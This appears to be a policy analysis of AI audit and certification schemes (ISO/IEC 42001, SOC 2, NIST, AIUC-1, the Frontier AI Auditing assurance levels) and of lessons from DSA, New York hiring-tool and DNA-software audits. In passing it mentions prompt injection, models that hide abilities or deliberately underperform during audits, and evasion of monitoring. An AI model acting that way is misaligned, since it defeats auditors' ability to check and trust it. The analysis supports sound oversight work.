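A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the certifiers' work. It was released on 7 July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). According to *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, it builds on the general rules for bodies that certify management systems and adds requirements specific to AI, including on the certifiers' competence. This should make two certifiers more likely to reach the same decision about the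 same company, but the standard doesn't add any requirement for how an AI system must behave.

The certificate is a statement that the management system conforms to the standard within a stated scope. It is normally valid for three years, with yearly visits during that time. Readers need to check the scope, because a company could certify the department that runs its customer-service chatbot and leave out its research laboratory. Even within the scope, companies set many of their own objectives, as they do under the AICPA's trust services criteria.

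The certificate also doesn't show how often the system fails. The accounting firm Sensiba notes that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether an agent's safeguards work or how severely the agent fails when they don't. Sensiba has a reason to stress this, because it sells audits under a scheme that does test agents, but its description of the standard is fair.

### SOC 2 reports

Companies use SOC 2 reports to show customers that they handle data and run services responsibly. In the more demanding version, type 2, a certified public accountant tests whether the company's controls worked over a period, often six to 12 months, and lists any exceptions. For an AI service, the accountant might pick 25 changes to the system from a log and check that an authorised person approved each one.

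The auditor's conclusion covers controls over security and whichever of the other four categories the company chose, such as privacy or availability. It provides little information about whether the model gives dangerous answers, unless the company made commitments about that to its customers.

The AICPA has not yet issued AI-specific criteria for SOC 2, but Umesh (2026) reported in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that its proposed update includes new "points of focus" on AI. These cover topics such as AI governance, model monitoring, training data management, prompt manipulation (input designed to make a model do something it shouldn't) and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If approved, the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and companies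 could adopt them earlier.

Points of focus are weaker than criteria. Under the current rules, they describe things a company may want to consider when meeting a criterion, and the auditor does not have to assess whether the company addressed each one. If the AICPA keeps this approach, a company that checks its model's behaviour daily and one that checks it twice a year might both satisfy the same criterion.

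O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reported in November that the AICPA also wants to update its criteria for how companies describe their systems in SOC 2 reports. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists this description among the places where AI matters. A clear description would at least let customers see which parts of a service depend on AI.

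Customers may never see the details of an AI evaluation. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that most people who present evaluation results to customers copy the SOC approach and produce something like a summary SOC 3 report. SOC 3 reports are for general use and leave out the auditor's individual tests and their results.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations of any size and industry. It groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the framework offers no direct route to certification.

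Guidance meant to fit a bank, a hospital and a two-person start-up has to leave many choices open, and somebody has to make those choices before an auditor can audit against it. Suppose a hospital has a chatbot that advises patients on how urgently they need care, and wants an audit against general guidance that AI systems should be evaluated regularly for safety risks. The hospital could rewrite the guidance as follows.

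| What the advice leaves open | A possible criterion for the hospital |
|---|---|
| How often is "regularly"? | Every 30 days, and before any change of model |
| What counts as evaluating? | Staff put 500 stored questions to the live chatbot, and two nurses mark the answers with a written guide |
| Which safety risks? | Telling a patient to wait when the guide calls for care the same day |
| What happens after a bad result? | The medical director switches the chatbot off if more than five answers fail |

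Two auditors could apply the criteria in the right-hand column and nearly always agree. But the hospital chose the 30 days, the 500 questions and the limit of five failures, so these are entity-developed criteria, and NIST's public consultation is not evidence that they are suitable. Another hospital could allow 50 failures and also truthfully say that it had followed the same advice. Readers would learn very little from the phrase "aligned with the NIST framework" in a report unless the report included the rewritten criteria.

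Much more of this rewriting may follow. Supkis Cheek predicted in the Journal of Accountancy that unless the United States soon produced its own standards, many narrow criteria for particular industries or technologies would become best practice.

### AIUC-1 and the joint offering with the AICPA

AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), turns general guidance into specific requirements for AI agents. According to KPMG (2026), it puts several frameworks into operation, including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls address risks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.

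Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC staff look for gaps in the company's safeguards and paperwork and help close them. AIUC then tests the agent with realistic attacks. Finally, an auditor such as Schellman examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. After that, AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the company's controls are audited every year.

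Under this scheme, an outside tester produces evidence about the system's behaviour, which the other four don't require. KPMG announced in August 2026 that one of its own agents, aIQ Capture, had received the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. The tests covered prompt injection, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and requests in high-risk fields. The announcement doesn't give the number of failures or the pass mark.

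Even a perfect score on 900 tests would support only modest claims about each risk. If 150 of those tests were independent, representative prompt injections and the agent resisted all of them, a tester could be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate was below about 2%. A rate near 2% might still be high enough for an attack to succeed if the attacker could send thousands of emails.

CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says the certificate demonstrates that an organisation "takes AI governance seriously", which no auditor could measure. A more defensible reading is that a particular agent had the required controls at the time of the audit and went through AIUC's tests. Zeltser identifies several things that this may leave out:

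- The standard does not define "AI agent", so the company decides what to certify, including which tools and data the audit covers.
- In the areas of safety and society, some requirements call for judgement, and documents alone can satisfy them.
- The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers have to ask for the latest quarterly results.

The quarterly tests reduce the problem of systems that change, but a company may still update its agent several times between two tests.

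*AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the AICPA and AIUC's joint certification as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The certification is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. Combining the two makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company's general controls and AIUC-1 covers the AI agent.

The AICPA's own trust services criteria are suitable by definition, but the partnership alone does not make AIUC-1 suitable. An accountant who gave an opinion against AIUC-1's controls would have to examine where they came from and how precise they are. AIUC developed the controls with a consortium of corporate security leaders, which had more than 60 members according to Schellman and more than 250 by the time of KPMG's announcement. These leaders know what corporate buyers need, so the controls are probably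 relevant to those buyers. Whether AIUC-1 counts as established criteria depends on how openly AIUC consulted everyone else, including the public.

### Who earns money from each scheme

| Scheme | Who controls the text | Who earns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The developer | The audit firm, and the developer if a good report helps sales |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and the IEC | Standards bodies that sell copies, and certifiers |
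| SOC 2 | The AICPA | Certified public accountants, who alone may issue the reports |
| NIST framework | A US government agency | Consultants and auditors, since NIST gives the text away |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | AIUC and the auditors it accredits |

Under most of these schemes, the company being examined chooses and pays its examiner, as companies usually do in financial auditing. AIUC is more unusual because, as Zeltser points out, it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the issuers they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also helps companies prepare for the tests it then runs, which resembles the self-review that makes practitioners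 refuse assurance work.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes damage. This argument is reasonable for losses the insurance covers. But if a policy pays at most $1 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the agent causes $1 million or $50 million of harm. It also loses nothing when the people harmed have no claim against the policyholder. The founders' argument is therefore weakest for the catastrophic risks that concern governments most.

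Investors expect the market to grow. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC raised $15 million in its first funding round. One of the investors was a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the kind of models that agents run on. PwC launched its own "Assurance for AI" services in June 2025 (PwC, 2025).

Some firms have several roles. KPMG sells AI assurance, holds an AIUC-1 certificate and has joined the consortium that helps shape the standard. BSI and Schellman sell audits for both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, so they gain when buyers want both. Sensiba, which became a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor in November 2026, also sells agreed-upon procedures for AI and tells customers that the reports "shorten sales cycles". These interests give the firms little reason to tell a client that a scheme isn't worth the money, though they don't make the firms' work wrong.

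### "Frontier AI Auditing" and its four levels

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed proposal for going beyond these schemes. They argue that auditors should examine a whole AI company, because a correct finding about one part can give a false picture of the rest. For example, a developer might have strong filters on its public chatbot but carelessly store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A thief could then run the model without the filters.

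Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Typical work | Example of a conclusion | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months, testing one system from outside with some internal information | The auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
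| AAL-2 | Several months, with internal documents, interviews and deeper access to models | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with access to everything | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring system, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
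| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that include the hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

Higher levels require more evidence but do not supply criteria. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no "universally accepted or sufficiently granular set of auditing criteria". They want auditors to apply predefined criteria drawn from laws, standards, industry practice and companies' own commitments, and experts to fill the gaps. Auditors should also follow a standard process, they argue, and record their work well enough for others to reproduce it.

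At the same time, they want auditors to be free to choose their own metrics, testing methods and conditions for success. A fixed checklist would soon be out of date, and developers could satisfy it while leaving serious risks unexamined. But if every auditor improvised, nobody could compare the results. One of their solutions is for auditors to register their questions, metrics and conditions for success before seeing any results.

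This is a good way to combine rules with judgement, as long as the auditor can't change the pass mark afterwards. An auditor who suspects partway through an audit that a model is hiding its abilities should be able to add tests. But registration only holds each auditor to their own choices, so two auditors could still register different pass marks for the same model.

Some of the paper's examples show how hard it is to audit without agreed criteria. One example of an overall conclusion is that "the risk posed by their models is currently low". An auditor could spend years inside a company studying its models without learning what "low" means. The example for AAL-3 is much better, because it refers to an agreed threshold for the size of a training run.

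The levels could also confuse readers who know the accounting terms. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance", but their levels reflect both the strength of the evidence and how much of the company the auditor examines. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor could reach reasonable assurance about one narrow fact in three weeks. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

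Brown objects more broadly to efforts to redesign the assurance profession for AI. He doesn't name this paper, but it proposes its own assurance levels, independence rules and report contents. Brown argues that ISAE 3000 already covers most of this, and that the field should work on criteria and on practical questions, such as how many of a model's outputs make a sufficient sample. His firm, BABL AI, audits AI systems and trains auditors, so it would benefit if the field took this advice.

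Brown is right that another set of assurance levels will not produce the missing criteria. But ISAE 3000 doesn't cover how to detect a secret training run or a model that deliberately underperforms, and Brundage and colleagues give auditors much more help with such problems. Brown says that the people best placed to test AI often lack training in assurance, and that assurance specialists often lack the technical knowledge to do so.

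Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that could gain from more audits, including AIUC and the model testers METR and Apollo Research. The paper says that fees should never depend on an audit's findings, and that from AAL-3 upwards someone other than the audited company must pay. This would make it easier for an auditor to criticise a developer, but auditors as a group would still profit from rules that required more audits.

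## What happened when technology audits ran on vague or narrow criteria

Auditors have already examined social networks, hiring software and DNA software using criteria with weaknesses similar to those in AI audits. European law required auditors to check whether large online platforms met broad duties, and New York City based audits of hiring tools on a single narrow metric. American crime laboratories followed a standard that specified what to test in their DNA software but not which results counted as a pass.

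### Large online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) reserves its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets duties that range from giving users a point of contact to assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

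*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance and give a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" conclusion on each duty. They must also state their criteria, which they have to base on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about that benchmark, the conclusion is "positive with comments".

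#### Who defined the unclear terms

The DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that Facebook took this to mean within 72 hours. An auditor who thought 24 hours more reasonable could say so in a comment, but Facebook would still pass under the Commission's rule. Platforms must also suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven infringements in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient.

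Both definitions are easy to measure, and two auditors with the same records would probably agree on whether Facebook had kept to them. They are weak on neutrality because the company being examined chose the numbers.

EY, which audited Facebook, copied the text of each duty into its report as the criterion and added Meta's definition where there was one. Its contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions insufficient. The 2025 audit report on the Google Play app store likewise makes management responsible for "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks" (Google, 2025).

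This resembles the ICAEW's advice on vague laws, but ISAE 3000 still requires the practitioner to judge whether the resulting criteria are suitable. Where Meta had no definition, the only criterion left was the law's vague wording. For example, Meta had not defined how fast it must process reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority.

Holznagel argues that auditors should interpret the law themselves, since their task is to assess compliance with the DSA and not with the platform's reading of it. He accepts that this would make audits more subjective, but thinks that differing views could help build a consensus on what the law requires. That could work for a regulator who reads all the reports, but the approach would also let a platform look for an auditor who interprets the law leniently.

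The DSA requires terms and conditions to be in clear and plain language. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, made this vague requirement more precise by applying specific readability tests and disclosing its benchmark. A readability score captures only part of what makes a contract clear, but another auditor could repeat the tests.

#### The same duties, tested differently

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. EY wrote the reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG wrote the report on TikTok.

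| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | EY compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | EY checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | KPMG lacked the evidence to tell whether the settings had worked throughout the period |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users who are minors with "reasonable certainty" | EY "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube told minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure | The criterion was the age the user had stated | KPMG gave no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors |
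| Use no sensitive data, such as health or religion, to target ads | Advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Advertisers were responsible by contract for the data they used | A filter blocked ads that contained banned keywords |

Under Meta's definition, a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 counted as an adult. Meta could therefore comply without finding out how many of its users had lied about their age.

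Solarova and colleagues point out that TikTok did worst where its auditor admitted what it could not establish, while the other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. Four reports from two firms are a small sample, and the public versions leave out confidential annexes, so real differences between the platforms may explain some of the pattern. If the pattern is general, auditors and platforms benefit from saying less about the limits of their tests.

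Criteria that only repeat the law can also make an auditor miss a problem. Large platforms must offer users recommendations that don't depend on profiling. Critics complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after users chose it. EY did not mention this, and Holznagel says this was because EY never worked out what an effective choice would require.

#### Systemic risks

The duties on systemic risk are the closest to AI safety. Platforms must identify and assess risks, such as those to public health and fundamental rights, and take reasonable measures against them. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure. They rarely checked whether it had found the right risks.

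A platform must assess risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to make this assessment. None proposed a definition of "critical impact", so the platforms could still decide for themselves what counted.

The Commission's rules require auditors to check a platform's procedures and to analyse whether its measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". But the rules provide no scale for measuring any of these qualities, and the auditors had few precedents.

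FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on these duties. The DSA lists factors that a platform must consider, and FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed several of them, including its recommendation system and its advertising. An auditor can therefore reach a firm negative conclusion on a vague duty if something the law names is plainly missing, but will find it much harder to judge whether a complete assessment is good enough.

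#### Where auditors declined to conclude

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was investigating them. EY argued that the Commission might hold significant evidence that the auditor had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in Article 37 and notes that, by EY's own account, Meta had cooperated fully. The practice followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

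These gaps can make results look better than they are. Meta (2024) announced that it had fully complied with over 90% of the 54 provisions "that received conclusions", or at least 49. If the 54 are Facebook's, including the 14 provisions without a conclusion lowers the share with confirmed full compliance to about 72% (49 of 68).

FTI gave conclusions on X's risk duties despite an open investigation. It left out other duties only because it lacked evidence, according to the report published by X (2024). X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired BDO for the second round. BDO followed the industry guidance and gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating.

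#### Results of the first two rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the first two rounds.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the comparison | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

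The Commission's rules require a negative overall opinion if even one duty gets a negative conclusion, so most overall opinions are negative. A platform that fails one duty out of 80 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 40. In 2025, only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

The rising share of positive conclusions also calls for caution, because the three shares add up to 100% and so seem to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. Auditors treated similar situations differently. X had no negative conclusion on any duty in 2025 but received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason.

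The figures for individual duties suggest how vague criteria affect conclusions. In 2025, auditors gave these conclusions on a broad duty and a more specific one:

| | Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | Notify people of decisions on reported content (Article 16(5)) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 32% | 19% |
| Positive with comments | 45% | 19% |
| Negative | 5% | 43% |
| No conclusion | 18% | 19% |

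An auditor can easily identify a failure when a notification is late or doesn't explain how to appeal, but a poor risk assessment is easier to pass with comments. Platforms may be worse at sending notifications than at assessing risks, but KPMG connects the many comments on risk duties with their "broad and subjective interpretation" and sees a need for more guidance. As a DSA auditor, KPMG has some interest in blaming the guidance rather than the auditing.

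#### The 2026 round

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the latest round on 1 December, before some platforms had published their 2026 reports. The main change concerned children. Most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines on protecting minors that the Commission published in July 2025, and Snapchat added the risk of criminals recruiting children to its report.

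Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. External guidelines make it harder for a company to choose the criteria it is audited against, though they still leave some room for judgement, since a platform can argue that its measures are proportionate.

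#### What carries over to AI

The DSA experience applies to AI more directly than the New York or DNA cases, because the law now covers a leading AI product. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and the extra duties apply from the end of December (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). The first audit report is due within a year of the start of the audited period, so ChatGPT's should be complete by about the end of 2027.

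The auditor will have to judge how OpenAI assessed risks that have no settled benchmarks, starting from OpenAI's own benchmarks. The European Commission tells auditors who examine chat functions built on large language models to assess the company's internal controls first and to choose their tests based on how robust those controls are. If auditors follow the pattern of the first rounds, readers will learn more from the report about OpenAI's paperwork than about ChatGPT's effects on its users.

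Standard scenarios may be a better remedy than more numbers. *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, the German think tank SNV's 2023 response to the draft audit rules, asked for standard descriptions of systemic risks in the form of scenarios, but criticised the use of metrics for their probability and severity. For AI, every auditor might examine how a developer handles a user in a mental health crisis who talks to a chatbot for hours each night. Audits would then examine the same situation without a made-up probability, though auditors would still need to agree on what good handling looks like.

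### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

#### The impact ratio

Unlike the DSA, the New York rules specify exactly what to calculate. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often.

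If a tool passes 80 of 200 men and 48 of 150 women, the calculation by sex is:

men: 80 / 200 = 40%

women: 48 / 150 = 32%

impact ratio for women: 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80

Any two competent auditors with the same records would get 0.80, so the ratio meets the test of measurability. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although it might break other laws against discrimination. Many people borrow a threshold from federal guidelines, which generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in this example would fall below 0.80 if it passed one fewer woman.

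The ratio also leaves out much of what a job applicant would want to know. It doesn't cover age or disability, or measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose at random would therefore score close to 1.

Even for sex and race, the impact ratio can look good when one group has a much lower chance of an interview. If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 18 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a ninth of men's.

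The rules also allow auditors to pool data from several employers in some circumstances, which can make opposite biases cancel out:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio of the lower rate to the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

An auditor could calculate the pooled figure correctly and publish a perfect result for a tool that produces a large gap at each employer.

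#### Few published audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check whether 391 employers had published what the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that the employer used a tool. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

The missing reports do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that replace human decisions or substantially assist them, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

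The same discretion may explain the good ratios. An employer that saw a ratio of 0.5 had reason to decide its tool was out of scope, or to stop using it, before publishing anything. The published audits are therefore poor evidence of how hiring tools perform in general.

The New York State Comptroller later reviewed how the city enforced the law and published the results in December 2025. The city department in charge had received only two complaints in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools did not reach the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

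Those numbers show weak enforcement, which a better measure of bias would not have fixed. The vague scope contributed to the weak enforcement, because it is hard to pursue an employer for not having an audit without first establishing that it needed one.

#### What carries over to AI

The impact ratio most closely resembles an AI safety benchmark with a fixed scoring rule, such as a limit on harmful answers to a set of test questions. Auditors would agree on the score, but readers might mistake it for a judgement on everything the law was meant to protect. Developers could also choose what to publish, as employers apparently did.

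A regulator should find it easier to establish scope for frontier AI, since it could list the few companies that train the largest models. But legislators would have to specify whether a law covers models that a company uses only internally, or small changes to models that have already passed an audit.

### DNA software in American crime laboratories

Crime scene samples often contain DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly such a mixture points to a particular person and gives the result as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did instead. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

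A laboratory must run its own tests on the software before using it in casework. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences Standards Board published a standard for these tests, ASB 018, in 2020. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined whether tests that meet the standard also achieve its aims. They call the tests audits, although a laboratory that checks software for its own use would not count as an independent practitioner under ISAE 3000.

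#### The method

Jin and colleagues found five public reports on versions of STRmix, totaling more than 280 pages, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. They listed every action that ASB 018 says a laboratory "shall" take when testing the software. When they read each requirement as permissively as its wording allowed, all five audits complied.

They then worked out the aims of ASB 018 from its text and accompanying factsheet, and compared those aims with what the laboratories had done at five stages of the audit.

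| Stage | Aim | What compliant audits did |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two gave the software the true number of people in each mixture, which analysts have to estimate in real cases |
| Expectations | Compare results with specifications set in advance | Described acceptable results with words such as "high", "generally" and "close" |
| Measurement | Run enough tests on varied samples | Tested anything from 17 to 40 five-person mixtures without explaining why that was enough |
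| Judgement | Decide which results are unacceptable and limit the software's use accordingly | None used failures to set limits on the types of sample the software may analyse |
| Communication | Let outsiders check the work | Often described the test samples only as "varying" |

The difference in scope matters because analysts often misjudge the number of people in a mixture. In one New York audit, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, which led to some of the software's errors. An audit that supplies the right number leaves out a common cause of wrong results. Some reports also stated that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but the laboratories had not tested this.

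Small samples also weaken the measurements. If each five-person mixture counted as one independent trial and none failed, 17 mixtures would rule out only failure rates above about 16% at 95% confidence, and 40 would rule out rates above about 7%.

#### No result could fail

In the Maryland audit, the rate of false positives reached 1.3% in some tests and that of false negatives reached 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". At a rate of 1.3%, the software would wrongly point towards 13 of every 1,000 people who had not contributed to a sample, which a defence lawyer might find far too many. The laboratory never said what rate would have been too high, so no result could have counted as a failure. One New York report stated that false positives were "not a failure of STRmix".

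ASB 018 defines validation partly in terms of "predetermined specifications", but doesn't require laboratories to write any. It tells them to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate of the number of people who contributed to a sample. A laboratory can address accuracy by measuring it only on the easiest samples, those from one person, as all five laboratories did.

In assurance terms, ASB 018 is closer to an auditing standard than to criteria. It governs how laboratories do the work but leaves them to set the benchmark for the software, and they did not set one. Its developers had followed formal rules on openness, balance and consensus, but those rules did not prevent the gap. Jin and colleagues cite a more demanding test by Lam and others, who had carried out audits under Local Law 144. Under that test, requirements should be "verifiable or observable conditions"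 on which an auditor can form an unambiguous opinion.

#### How strong the evidence is

ASB 018 cannot have caused all the weaknesses in these audits, because three of the five predate it and only the Maryland report claims to comply with it. The study shows that the standard would let such audits pass, but it doesn't show that the standard made laboratories do worse work. The researchers deliberately chose the most permissive reading, so a stricter assessor might have failed some of the audits.

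The makers of STRmix say 91 American laboratories use it, so five reports may not be typical. Two of the study's authors frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving DNA evidence, so they know the field well but may also hold firm views about it.

However, courts give compliance some weight. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with this and another standard in favour of admitting the software's results. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, courts excluded results from samples outside the range the laboratory had tested. Defendants cannot make that argument if a laboratory sets no such limits.

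#### What carries over to AI

Laboratories can test DNA software on mixtures from known people, so they know the right answers and can count errors. AI evaluators also know the right answers for some tests, but nobody knows whether a model will behave safely in every future conversation. A maximum error rate should therefore have been easier to set for DNA software than it will be for AI, but the laboratories didn't set one.

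Much the same lesson about scope applies to AI audits. A developer might claim that its staff will catch a model's dangerous actions before they cause harm. An audit of the model alone wouldn't support that claim. The auditor would have to test the model and the staff together, for instance by planting dangerous actions and counting how many the staff stop.

### Which failures better criteria would have prevented

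Some of these failures came from the criteria, but others would have happened even with perfect ones.

| Failure | Main cause | Would better criteria alone have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook chose its own meaning of "frequently" | Criteria | Yes, if someone independent had set the number |
| Auditors skipped duties under investigation | Industry guidance, perhaps fear of liability | No |
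| X replaced a critical auditor | Auditor dependence | No |
| KPMG could not tell whether TikTok's settings had worked all year | Lack of evidence | Probably not |
| A perfect impact ratio can hide a large gap | Criteria | Yes |
| The city found one case where the Comptroller found 17 | Weak enforcement | Only partly, by making the law's scope clearer |
| Laboratories never said which error rate was too high | Criteria | Yes |
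| STRmix's developers may have done parts of some audits | Auditor dependence | Only if the standard also said who must do the work |

The causes can also reinforce each other. Vague criteria make it easier for an auditor that depends on a client to please it, because nobody can show that a generous conclusion is wrong. If the DSA had defined an adequate risk assessment in detail, X would have gained less by replacing FTI with BDO, because BDO would have had to apply the same definition, though it could still have declined to give a conclusion.

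Access can be a larger problem for AI than it was for hiring tools. Anyone with a table of applicants can recalculate an impact ratio, but an auditor who wants to check a developer's claims about its strongest model needs the model, enough computing power to run it, and the test records. Without these, a precise criterion is of little use to the auditor. Even a legal right to data may not give an auditor sufficient evidence, especially when a system changes during the year, as KPMG found when it could not confirm TikTok's settings.

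Enforcement is the easiest of these problems to separate from criteria, because a second inspector can repeat the first one's work, as the Comptroller did. AI regulators could repeat a sample of audits each year.

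## How shared criteria make audits comparable

Two audits are comparable when readers can attribute a difference in their results to the subject matter. An audit result also depends on the criteria and the auditor, so both audits must use the same criteria and both auditors must do equivalent work. Suppose one auditor reports that a model passed, and another reports that a rival model failed. A hospital choosing between the two will probably infer that the first model is safer, but it can attribute the difference to the models only if the audits met both conditions.

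The same reasoning applies to one developer's audits over time. If a model fails this year and its successor passes next year, the successor may be safer, or the developer may have changed its criteria or its auditor.

### Two developers with the same score

Developers A and B each test a new model on the same benchmark for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks. Both models score 35%, and both developers release their models without extra safeguards. A's frontier AI framework requires extra safeguards at scores of 50% or higher, and B's requires them at 20% or higher. An auditor who checks each developer against its own framework must give A a clean report and B an adverse one.

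Neither report contains a mistake. B broke a promise, which matters to anyone who relied on it. But the two developers did the same thing with equally capable models, and a reader who saw only the conclusions would think worse of B because its rule was stricter. If both had to meet a shared threshold of 30%, the auditor would fault both.

| Score of a model released without extra safeguards | A's threshold (50%) | B's threshold (20%) | Shared threshold (30%) |
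|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| 25% | Complies | Breach | Complies |
| 35% | Complies | Breach | Breach |
| 55% | Breach | Breach | Breach |

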